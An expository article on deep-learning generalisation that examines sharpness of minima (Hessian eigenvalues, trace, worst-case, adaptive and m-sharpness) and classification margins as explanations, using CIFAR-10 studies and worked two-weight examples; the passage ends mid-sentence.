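# Sharpness of minima and classification margins as explanations of generalisation in deep convolutional networks

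## Test accuracy, overfitting and the two proposed explanations

In machine learning, a model generalises when it does well on data that was not used to train it. Deep convolutional networks, the image classifiers that came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s, generalise well even though they usually have far more adjustable weights than training images and training often brings their error on those images to zero. Their results often contradict a textbook by Hastie and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), which warns that such a model "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly".

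Some settings of a network's weights that classify every training image correctly also classify new images well, while others do no better than guessing. Researchers have proposed many quantities for telling them apart, and two families have drawn particular attention. One measures the flatness of the training loss around the trained weights. The other measures the margin, which is roughly how far the training examples lie from the boundary where the network would change its answer.

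### From pixels to a loss

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

A convolutional network processes such an image with filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across it. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. An example filter in the Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* covers 5×5 pixels in three colours and so has 75 weights. A unit connected separately to every value in a CIFAR-10 image would need 3,072. A filter's output is a map of where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. A layer applies many filters side by side, and the next layer's filters work on the resulting maps.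 Between layers the network applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the group of images in the current training step. VGG, a common architecture, is a plain stack of layers with 3×3 filters. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers around it and add it to the block's output.

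The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. For training, the logits $z_j$ become probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log p_y .$$

If a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, gives a picture of a cat the logits 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 0.936 and the loss is 0.066. As the correct logit's lead over the others grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

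Training means adjusting the weights to lower the average loss over the training images. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, write the basic step, gradient descent, as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the training loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient $\nabla L$ from a small random batch of images instead of the whole training set. The batch size is the number of images in it, and smaller batches make the steps noisier. A minimum, in what follows, is a setting of the weights at which the training loss is as low as training can bring it, often near zero.

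Training error is the share of training images that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the share of unseen images it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, though some researchers use the losses instead. When training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any training settings. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, although the random labels could not help them classify new images. Training took longer by only a small constant factor.

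The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of the networks when trained without weight decay or data augmentation. They include small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and fully connected networks, which have no filters.

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
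| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks fitted random labels, and they fitted images of random noise sooner. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with that fraction to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels but 0.11% test accuracy.

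The number of weights cannot explain these results. The small Inception network has about 33 weights for every training image, whether it scores 85.75% or 9.78%. The gap on true labels also does not consistently rise or fall with the number of weights across architectures, since the network with the fewest weights in the table has the largest gap and the one with the most has the second largest.

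Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any values assigned to n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28×28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The construction orders the examples along one direction and gives each its own ReLU unit, which switches on just before its example. One can then set the units' weights in order, fitting each example without changing the network's output on the earlier ones. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so the evidence that SGD finds memorising solutions in practice comes from the experiment.

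The same problem affects the classical measures of capacity, which describe everything a family of models could fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the family can match random labels. These networks match them nearly perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum and the resulting bound on test error is too loose to be informative.

The techniques that practitioners use against overfitting explain only part of the networks' test accuracy. Weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) and data augmentation (here, random crops of the images) together raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the same two techniques plus dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised accuracy much more, from 59.80% to 77.84%. Even without them, accuracy on ImageNet was far above the 0.1% expected from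 guessing.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the republished version of the paper, turned the experiment into a test for any proposed explanation. The test computes the proposed quantity for a network trained with true labels and for one trained with random labels. If the two values agree, the quantity cannot explain generalisation. However, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that random labels change the data artificially, so a quantity that separates them from true labels may still be useless for comparing networks that people would actually train.

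Wilson argues that these results are not mysterious, because a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions behaves the same way. He reproduces the pattern with a polynomial of order 150 whose higher-order terms carry heavier penalties. It fits structured data with a smooth curve and pure noise with an erratic one. The general phenomenon is called benign overfitting. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that in linear regression, the perfect fit with the smallest weights predicts nearly as well as possible under explicit conditions on the data. Wilson also notes that a network with millions of weights may compress to a small file, and that a bound based on compressed size guarantees a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6% for one such network, with 95% confidence. These arguments are persuasive against the idea that overfitting theory has collapsed, but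 they leave open which property of a trained convolutional network distinguishes it as a solution that generalises well. Flatness and margins are two proposed answers.

### Flat minima and wide margins

A minimum is flat if moving all the weights slightly barely raises the training loss, and sharp if it raises it a lot. A long-standing explanation of generalisation is that flat minima generalise better, partly because their weights need only be specified roughly and so have a short description. Wilson adds that flat solutions take up a larger share of the space of possible weights as a network grows, so training is more likely to end in one, which would help explain why bigger networks often do better. Matveev and colleagues call the link disputed, citing studies that found little correlation between sharpness and test performance, or even better performance at sharper minima. A linear model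 in Zhang and colleagues' original paper is also hard to reconcile with the flatness explanation. The model has more weights than examples, and the loss has the same curvature at every perfect fit, yet some perfect fits generalise and others do not.

According to the margin account, a network with large output margins on its training examples will make fewer mistakes on new ones. The output margin of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. For the cat picture with logits 4 (cat), 1 (dog) and 0 (ship), it is 4 − 1 = 3. If the logits were 2.1, 2.0 and −1, the answer would still be right, but the margin would be only 0.1, and a slight change to the picture might change the answer to "dog". If the picture with logits 4, 1 and 0 really showed a dog, the margin would be 1 − 4 = −3, and a negative margin means a mistake. Support vector machines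 and boosting, two older classification methods, have similar margin theories.

Raw output margins have the weakness that they depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every logit, so the cat picture's margin goes from 3 to 6 and its loss from 0.066 to 0.003, but the network's answer to every image stays the same. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The two sets of raw margins looked alike, so raw margins fail the random-label test. After they divided the margins by a measure of the size of the weights and the input, the margins were visibly smaller for random labels. An alternative is to measure how far an image, or its representation at an inner layer, must move before the network's answer changes.

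Sharpness concerns changes to the weights with the images held fixed, while the distance to the decision boundary concerns changes to an image with the weights held fixed.

### Predicting, causing and optimising

People who say that flatness or margin "explains" generalisation may mean that the quantity predicts which networks have low test error, that changing it changes test error, or that adding it to the training objective gives better networks. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

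The usual measure of prediction is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares only how two quantities rank the same models. Here are four imaginary networks, all with zero training error.

| Network | Batch size | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 1 | 7% |
| B | 128 | 2 | 5% |
| C | 4,096 | 3 | 12% |
| D | 4,096 | 4 | 9% |

In four of the six pairs of networks (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), the sharper network also has the larger gap. In the other two (A and B, C and D), the sharper network has the smaller gap. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the quantities are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues computed tau for more than 40 quantities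 over 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of seven settings. Tau for the number of weights was −0.175 over all the networks. Among networks that differed only in depth it averaged −0.909, so the deeper networks, which had more weights, nearly always had the smaller gap.

The imaginary networks also show how a quantity can predict the gap without causing it. Sharpness here only indicates whether a network used small or large batches, and it ranks the networks within each group in the wrong order. There would be no reason to expect a smaller gap from making D flatter and changing nothing else. More generally, Jiang and colleagues explain that a training setting may shrink the gap by changing the measured quantity, or it may change the quantity and the gap separately, and the raw correlation can look the same in both cases.

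Changing one training setting can change several quantities at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Matveev and colleagues trained networks at a range of learning rates and found a critical value above which raising the rate tended to make the final minimum flatter but also made the weights larger. In some of their experiments, test error was lowest at an intermediate rate. If a higher learning rate gives a flatter minimum and better test accuracy, an experimenter therefore cannot attribute the improvement to flatness alone.

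Optimising a quantity directly does not settle whether it explains generalisation. Jiang and colleagues argue that a failure would prove little, because the added penalty may make training harder and keep the quantity from reaching its intended value, or SGD may already control the quantity without the penalty. Success is ambiguous too, since a new training objective changes more than the quantity it targets. Optimising a quantity can also raise test accuracy even when the quantity is a poor predictor of the generalisation gap. In Zhang and colleagues' runs without data augmentation, weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, raised test accuracy for four of the five networks, by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Yet when Jiang and colleagues used the size of the weights to rank their networks by generalisation gap, tau was 0.073, barely better than chance.

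## How the sharpness of a minimum is measured

To compare the sharpness of minima, a researcher must choose which small changes to the weights to consider and how to combine the resulting losses into one number. Different choices give different measures, which may rank the same networks differently.

A loss with only two weights shows how they work:

$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1w_2-1)^2 .$$

A minimum can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers might be trained to output 1 when its input is 1. Its squared error is zero wherever the product of the weights is 1, for instance at $w_1=w_2=1$. Raising both weights to 1.1 makes the product 1.21 and the loss 0.044. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 makes the product 0.99 and the loss only 0.0001.

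### The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature of the loss along $v$. At $w_1=w_2=1$ the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. The direction that raises both weights equally has eigenvalue 4, and the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally has eigenvalue 0. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}=4$, is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, always equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so here it is also 4.

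The Hessian of a real network is too large to write down. A ResNet-56 (a ResNet with 56 layers) that Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) trained on CIFAR-10 for *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* has 855,770 weights, so its Hessian has about 732 billion entries. But Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyHessian*, which presents a software library of the same name, how to multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming it. One computes the gradient, takes its dot product with a fixed vector $v$, and differentiates the result. This gives $Hv$ and takes about as much computation as one gradient. In the example, with $v=(1,0)$, the dot product is $2(w_1w_2-1)w_2$. Its derivatives at the minimum are 2 and 2, which form the first column of $H$.

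Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the vector turns toward that eigenvector. Starting from (1, 0) in the example, the first product is (2, 2), which already points in the steep direction. The next multiplication makes the rescaled vector four times as long, so the largest eigenvalue is 4.

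The Lanczos method uses the same products more efficiently by keeping all the successive vectors and solving a small eigenvalue problem on the space they span. Böttcher and Wheeler ran a version of it twice, first to find the eigenvalue of largest absolute value. They then subtracted that value from every eigenvalue, which is easy to do inside the product, and searched again to find the other end of the range. For their ResNet-56, the two ends were 5007.9 and −16.4.

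Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by drawing a vector $z$ whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computing $z^\top Hz=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}z_iz_j$. Each diagonal term contributes $H_{ii}$ because $z_i^2=1$, and the other terms average to zero over many draws, so the average approaches the trace. In the example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 8 while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give 0, so the average is 4. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 random vectors for each estimate on a network.

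Yao and colleagues warn that a few top eigenvalues may not represent the loss around a network with millions of weights, so their library also computes the trace and the full eigenvalue distribution. Eigenvalues also vary widely between networks. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, found a largest eigenvalue of about 24 for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. It was about 1.0 when they trained the same network with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), their method for lowering the loss at the worst nearby weights.

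### Worst-case and average loss increase

Eigenvalues and traces describe the loss at a single point. The alternative is to move the weights by a definite amount and record how much the loss rises. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance $\rho$, called the radius:

$$S_{\max}(\rho)=\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\varepsilon)-L(w).$$

In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the worst move raises both weights to about 1.071 and the loss to 0.0214.

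Sharpness also depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. If each weight may move by up to 0.1 separately, the neighbourhood is a box instead of a ball, the loss is highest at the corner (1.1, 1.1), and the sharpness is 0.0441. With a million weights, the corner of a box is 1,000 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses another shape, which limits how much the change to each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and notes that a top eigenvalue does not distinguish between these notions of sharpness.

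Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used a box in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, an influential early study of sharpness. Weight $w_i$ could move by at most $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, and their measure was

$$\phi=100\times\frac{\max L(w+\varepsilon)-L(w)}{1+L(w)} .$$

Keskar and colleagues searched for the maximum with ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that handles box constraints. This search is inexact, and a large value might occur only in a tiny part of the space, so they repeated the measurement in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space.

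A common alternative is projected gradient ascent, which steps uphill and pulls the weights back to the edge of the neighbourhood whenever they leave it. The result can depend heavily on the step size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, therefore used Auto-PGD, which needs no step-size tuning, and found that about 20 steps were usually enough. Foret and colleagues take a single step during training, $\hat\varepsilon=\rho\,\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$, because they must repeat the calculation at every update. Any search that misses the true maximum underestimates the sharpness.

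Average-case sharpness replaces the worst move with random noise:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(\sigma)=\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w).$$

Each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. This is much easier to compute, since it only requires drawing noise several times, evaluating the loss each time and averaging. However, $\sigma$ is not comparable to the radius $\rho$. Noise with $\sigma=0.01$ on each of the ResNet-56's 855,770 weights moves the weight vector a distance of about 9.

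### How the measures are related for small moves

For small moves, the loss increases reduce to properties of the gradient and the Hessian. The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$L(w+\delta)\approx L(w)+\delta^\top\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

For Gaussian noise, the gradient term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point one way as the other. In the last term, $\mathbb E[\delta_i\delta_j]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

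$$S_{\text{avg}}(\sigma)\approx\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_iH_{ii}=\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

When random noise is added to the weights, the average increase in loss is half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* The result also holds away from a minimum, because the gradient term averages to zero.

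In the worst case the gradient does not average out. At a minimum it is zero, and the largest value of $\frac12\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$ over moves of length $\rho$ is $\frac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. Where the gradient is not zero, the first-order term dominates when $\rho$ is small enough, and the worst-case increase in loss is about $\rho\|\nabla L\|$. At $w_1=2$, $w_2=1$, for example, the gradient is (2, 4), with length 4.47. The worst move of length 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0453, of which the gradient accounts for 0.0447.

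This matters for trained networks because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training usually stops with a small nonzero gradient. The two terms are equal at $\rho=2\|\nabla L\|/\lambda_{\max}$. If training in the example had stopped at $w_1=1.01$, $w_2=1$, that radius would be about 0.014. At smaller radii, worst-case sharpness would mostly measure how far training had progressed.

The trace and the largest eigenvalue can also differ greatly as measures of the same minimum's sharpness. If only one of $N$ eigenvalues is nonzero, the worst move raises the loss $N$ times as much as a random move of the same length does on average. Keskar and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern. Around their sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

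### Small and large radii

The Taylor formulas are accurate only for small changes to the weights, as the example shows. In the example, the Hessian's trace equals its largest eigenvalue, so the formulas give the same estimate when $\rho = \sigma$.

| $\rho$ or $\sigma$ | Taylor estimate | Worst-case increase | Average increase | Increase along the flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.000201 | 0.000200 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
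| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0214 | 0.0201 | 0.000025 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.66 | 3 | 0.25 |

Moving a distance of 1 raises the loss even in the direction with zero curvature, because the points with zero loss lie on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ and a straight line does not stay on it.

Increasing the radius can also reverse which of two minima ranks as sharper. For example, the one-weight losses $x^2$ and $10x^2/(1+10x^2)$ both have a minimum at zero. The second has ten times the curvature there and is much higher at $x=0.1$ (0.091 against 0.01), but it never exceeds 1, while the first reaches 9 at $x=3$. It is therefore correct to call the second minimum sharper at a small radius and flatter at a large one.

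In real networks, a radius that looks tiny may already be too large for the Taylor formulas. Keskar and colleagues measured the sharpness of each network with $\epsilon=0.001$ and again with $\epsilon=0.0005$. If the loss were exactly quadratic, halving the box would divide the sharpness by four. For their four convolutional networks, it fell by a factor of about 3.2 to 4.2 after small-batch training and 2.5 to 5.3 after large-batch training. The inexact search may explain some of this, but the size of the loss increases suggests that the Taylor formulas also fail at this radius. One network trained with large batches had a sharpness of 925 in the larger box, so its loss rose by at least 9. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only about 2.3, so moving each weight by little more than 0.001 made the network much worse than guessing.

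Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with the problem by measuring sharpness over a range of radii, the smallest of which approximates the Taylor limits. In a 2026 comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that larger radii usually predict the generalisation gap better. They divide the average increase by $\sigma^2$ so that results at different noise levels have the same units.

### m-sharpness

Worst-case sharpness also depends on how many training images share one move of the weights. To compute m-sharpness, one divides the training set into groups of $m$ images, finds the worst move for each group separately, and averages the increases in loss. Foret and colleagues introduced it because SAM in practice computes a separate move for each small group of images. The worst move for the full training set is also allowed for every group, so m-sharpness is never lower than the sharpness of the full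 set.

To see how large the difference is in the two-weight loss, suppose the loss comes from two training examples with target outputs of 0.9 and 1.1. The average of their squared errors is $(w_1w_2-1)^2+0.01$, which has the same minimum and Hessian as before. With $\rho=0.1$, the full-set sharpness is still 0.021. With $m=1$, the first example's loss rises most when both weights go up, by 0.051, and the second's when both go down, by 0.046. The 1-sharpness is the average of these increases, 0.048, which is more than twice the full-set sharpness.

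The difference arises because the two examples have gradients of (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2), which cancel in the average but not one by one. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) use the same fact to explain the behaviour of SAM in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. For a simplified version of the method, they show that training approximately follows the gradient of

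$$L(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2+\frac{\rho}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}\,V(w),$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Near a minimum the middle term fades, and the last one grows as $m$ shrinks. With a cross-entropy loss, $V$ is also close to the Hessian near a minimum. So a method that looks for worst-case moves on small groups ends up penalising something like the trace, which is the average-case quantity.

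Foret and colleagues found that m-sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better as $m$ decreased, in two public collections of trained networks. The meaning of $m$ varies between papers, which matters when comparing results. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) uses the same idea as Foret and colleagues, defining m-sharpness as an average over all batches of size $m$. Luo and colleagues point to other work in which $m$ is the number of groups, so a larger $m$ means smaller groups.

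### Why pictures of the loss surface can mislead

Many papers illustrate flatness with a plot of the loss $L$ around the trained weights $w$. A researcher picks two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ in the space of weights, usually at random, and plots $L(w+\alpha\delta+\beta\eta)$ over a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

One difficulty in measuring sharpness is that the result can depend on the scale of the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained a nine-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 128 and 8,192 and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay, the reverse was true, although the small-batch network had the lower test error both times. The plots mostly reflected the size of the weights, because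 a move of fixed length disturbs small weights more. Batch normalisation, however, made the overall size of the weights irrelevant to the network's predictions.

Filter normalisation rescales each filter's part of the random direction to match the size of that filter in the network. This made the differences between the minima much smaller, and the flatter-looking minima had lower test error. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the plotted loss still explodes in some networks, because the normalisation limits the change in the weights but not the change in the layers' outputs.

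A more basic problem is that these plots leave out most of the dimensions. The curvature along a random direction with standard normal entries is, on average, the trace of the Hessian. If the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones, a plot along random directions will usually show a valley, even at a saddle, where the loss curves down in some directions. Böttcher and Wheeler tested this on an artificial loss that curves up in 1,000 directions and down in several hundred. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random projections showed the saddle.

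Plots along random directions also hid negative curvature in trained networks. Such a plot of the ResNet-56's loss showed a minimum, although the Hessian had an eigenvalue of −16.4. A DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers and many more shortcuts, had eigenvalues from −109.1 to 1937.5. Moving along its most negative direction led to a training loss more than ten times lower than at the supposed minimum, but the test loss there was large. Plotting the loss along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues makes such directions visible.

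Li and colleagues had anticipated the objection and mapped the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one across their pictures. Negative curvature was insignificant in convex-looking regions, and for a DenseNet it stayed below 1% of the positive curvature over a large area. The ratio for Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121 was 5.6%, so the amount of negative curvature that a picture fails to show seems to vary between trained networks.

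Plots of the loss surface and measurements of its curvature can also differ because they cover different distances. In Li and colleagues' plots, the loss surfaces of deep ResNets are steep and chaotic without shortcuts and smooth with them. But when Yao and colleagues removed the shortcuts from ResNets of 20 to 56 layers, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian generally increased only slightly. The Hessian describes the loss surface immediately around the trained weights, while the chaos in the plots lies mostly further out.

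## Rescaling the weights, and sharpness measures that survive it

Rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness of the minimum without changing any of the network's outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to argue that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation as they stand. This led other researchers to look for measures that do not depend on the scale of the weights.

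### One function, many values of sharpness

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. If all the weights in one layer are multiplied by $c$ and all the weights in the next layer are divided by $c$, the factor passes through the ReLU and cancels in the next layer. The network therefore gives every image the same logits, so its training error, test error and generalisation gap do not change. The same holds for convolutional layers.

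The Hessian does change. If $H$ is the Hessian of the two layers at the original weights, the Hessian at the new weights is

$$H'=DHD,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}c^{-1}I&0\\0&c\,I\end{pmatrix}.$$

Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of $c^2$, and those within the second layer grow by $c^2$.

The two-weight loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ behaves in this way. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1):

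$$H(1,1)=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H(10,\,0.1)=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&2\\2&200\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace rises from 4 to 200.02, and so does the largest eigenvalue, because the other eigenvalue is 0 at both points. The increase comes from the second weight, which is now so small that adding 0.01 to it changes the output by 10%, compared with 1% at (1, 1).

Rescaling the weights also changes worst-case sharpness. With a radius of 0.1, it is 0.021 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), a move of length 0.1 can set the second weight to zero, which makes the output zero for every input and raises the loss to 1. Dinh and colleagues apply the same argument to larger networks by shrinking one layer until it fits inside the radius, so that a move within the radius can set the whole layer to zero.

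Under an older definition, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, a minimum is flat if it lies in a large connected region of nearly constant loss. In the example, the loss stays below 0.01 between the curves $w_1w_2=0.9$ and $w_1w_2=1.1$. This strip narrows as $w_1$ grows, but its area between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=W$ is $0.2\ln W$, which has no upper limit. Every minimum on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ lies in this same infinite region, so they are all equally flat under this definition.

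For plain ReLU networks, the argument shows that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp equivalents, but not that every minimum has arbitrarily flat ones. In the example, the trace along the curve is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which never falls below 4. The proof also does not show that training ends at the sharp equivalents. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the large gradients that rescaling creates can push SGD out of the set of equivalent weights. Sharpness may therefore still correlate with test error among networks trained in the usual way, but it is difficult to treat it as the cause, since one can increase it at will without affecting the error.

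Dinh and colleagues also consider changing the variables that describe the weights. Suppose a loss has two minima, at $w=1$ and $w=8$, each with curvature 2. Written in terms of $u$, where $w=u^3$, the same loss has curvature 18 at the first minimum and 288 at the second. This example is artificial, but common techniques such as weight normalisation are also changes of variable. The objection also applies to margins, because the distance from an image to the decision boundary depends on how the pixels are scaled. Shifting an image by a few pixels can also move it a long way by the usual measure of distance.

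### Adaptive sharpness

If small weights are sensitive to moves of a fixed length, one remedy is to move each weight in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, call the result adaptive sharpness:

$$S_{\text{adaptive}}(\rho)=\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}L(w+|w|\odot u)-L(w),$$

where $|w|\odot u$ multiplies each entry of $u$ by the size of the corresponding weight. An entry of 0.1 thus means a 10% change, whether the weight is 10 or 0.1.

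In the two-weight example, changing the weights by relative amounts $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives a loss of $(w_1w_2(1+u_1)(1+u_2)-1)^2$. Every minimum has $w_1w_2=1$, so this equals $((1+u_1)(1+u_2)-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on the weights. At a radius of 0.1, adaptive sharpness is therefore 0.021 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

For small moves, the second-order Taylor expansion gives the same formulas as before, with a reweighted Hessian in place of the ordinary one:

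$$\tilde H_{ij}=H_{ij}\,|w_i|\,|w_j|,\qquad \mathrm{tr}(\tilde H)=\sum_iH_{ii}w_i^2 .$$

The trace of $\tilde H$ is $2\cdot1+2\cdot1=4$ at (1, 1) and $0.02\cdot100+200\cdot0.01=4$ at (10, 0.1). The rescaling cancels in general, because multiplying weights $i$ and $j$ by $c_i$ and $c_j$ without changing the network's function divides $H_{ij}$ by $c_ic_j$ and multiplies $|w_i||w_j|$ by the same factor.

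The cancellation is no longer exact if the allowed movement of each weight departs even slightly from being proportional to its size. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i|+1)$, and with $\epsilon=0.001$ the loss in the example still rises nine times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Kwon and colleagues also add a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, since a weight of exactly zero could not otherwise move.

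To test the measure, they trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of four settings and kept the networks with more than 99% training accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau between sharpness and the generalisation gap in loss. "Ball" and "box" are the two shapes of neighbourhood. Each single-setting row compares only networks that differ in that setting.

| Networks compared | Ball, ordinary | Ball, adaptive | Box, ordinary | Box, adaptive |
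|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

Most of the improvement comes from weight decay, as one would expect if scale was the problem. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises ordinary sharpness even where the network generalises better. For batch size and learning rate, ordinary sharpness already did almost as well. The coefficients are best cases, because for each measure Kwon and colleagues chose the radius that gave the highest correlation on these networks. Larger tests on newer architectures found much weaker correlations.

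### Other measures that ignore rescaling

*Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the smallest trace that a network can reach by rescaling its layers without changing its function. If $T_k$ is layer $k$'s part of the trace, rescaling the layer by $c_k$ divides $T_k$ by $c_k^2$, and the constants $c_k$ must multiply to 1. The smallest sum for $K$ layers is then $K(T_1T_2\cdots T_K)^{1/K}$. At (10, 0.1) this is $2\sqrt{0.02\cdot200}=4$, which equals the trace at (1, 1).

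One can also multiply the trace for a layer by the squared size of the layer's weights, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes. Relative flatness is a more refined version, and Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derive it from the way a single layer responds to changes in its inputs. If $\phi$ holds the activations that enter a layer with weight matrix $W$, then

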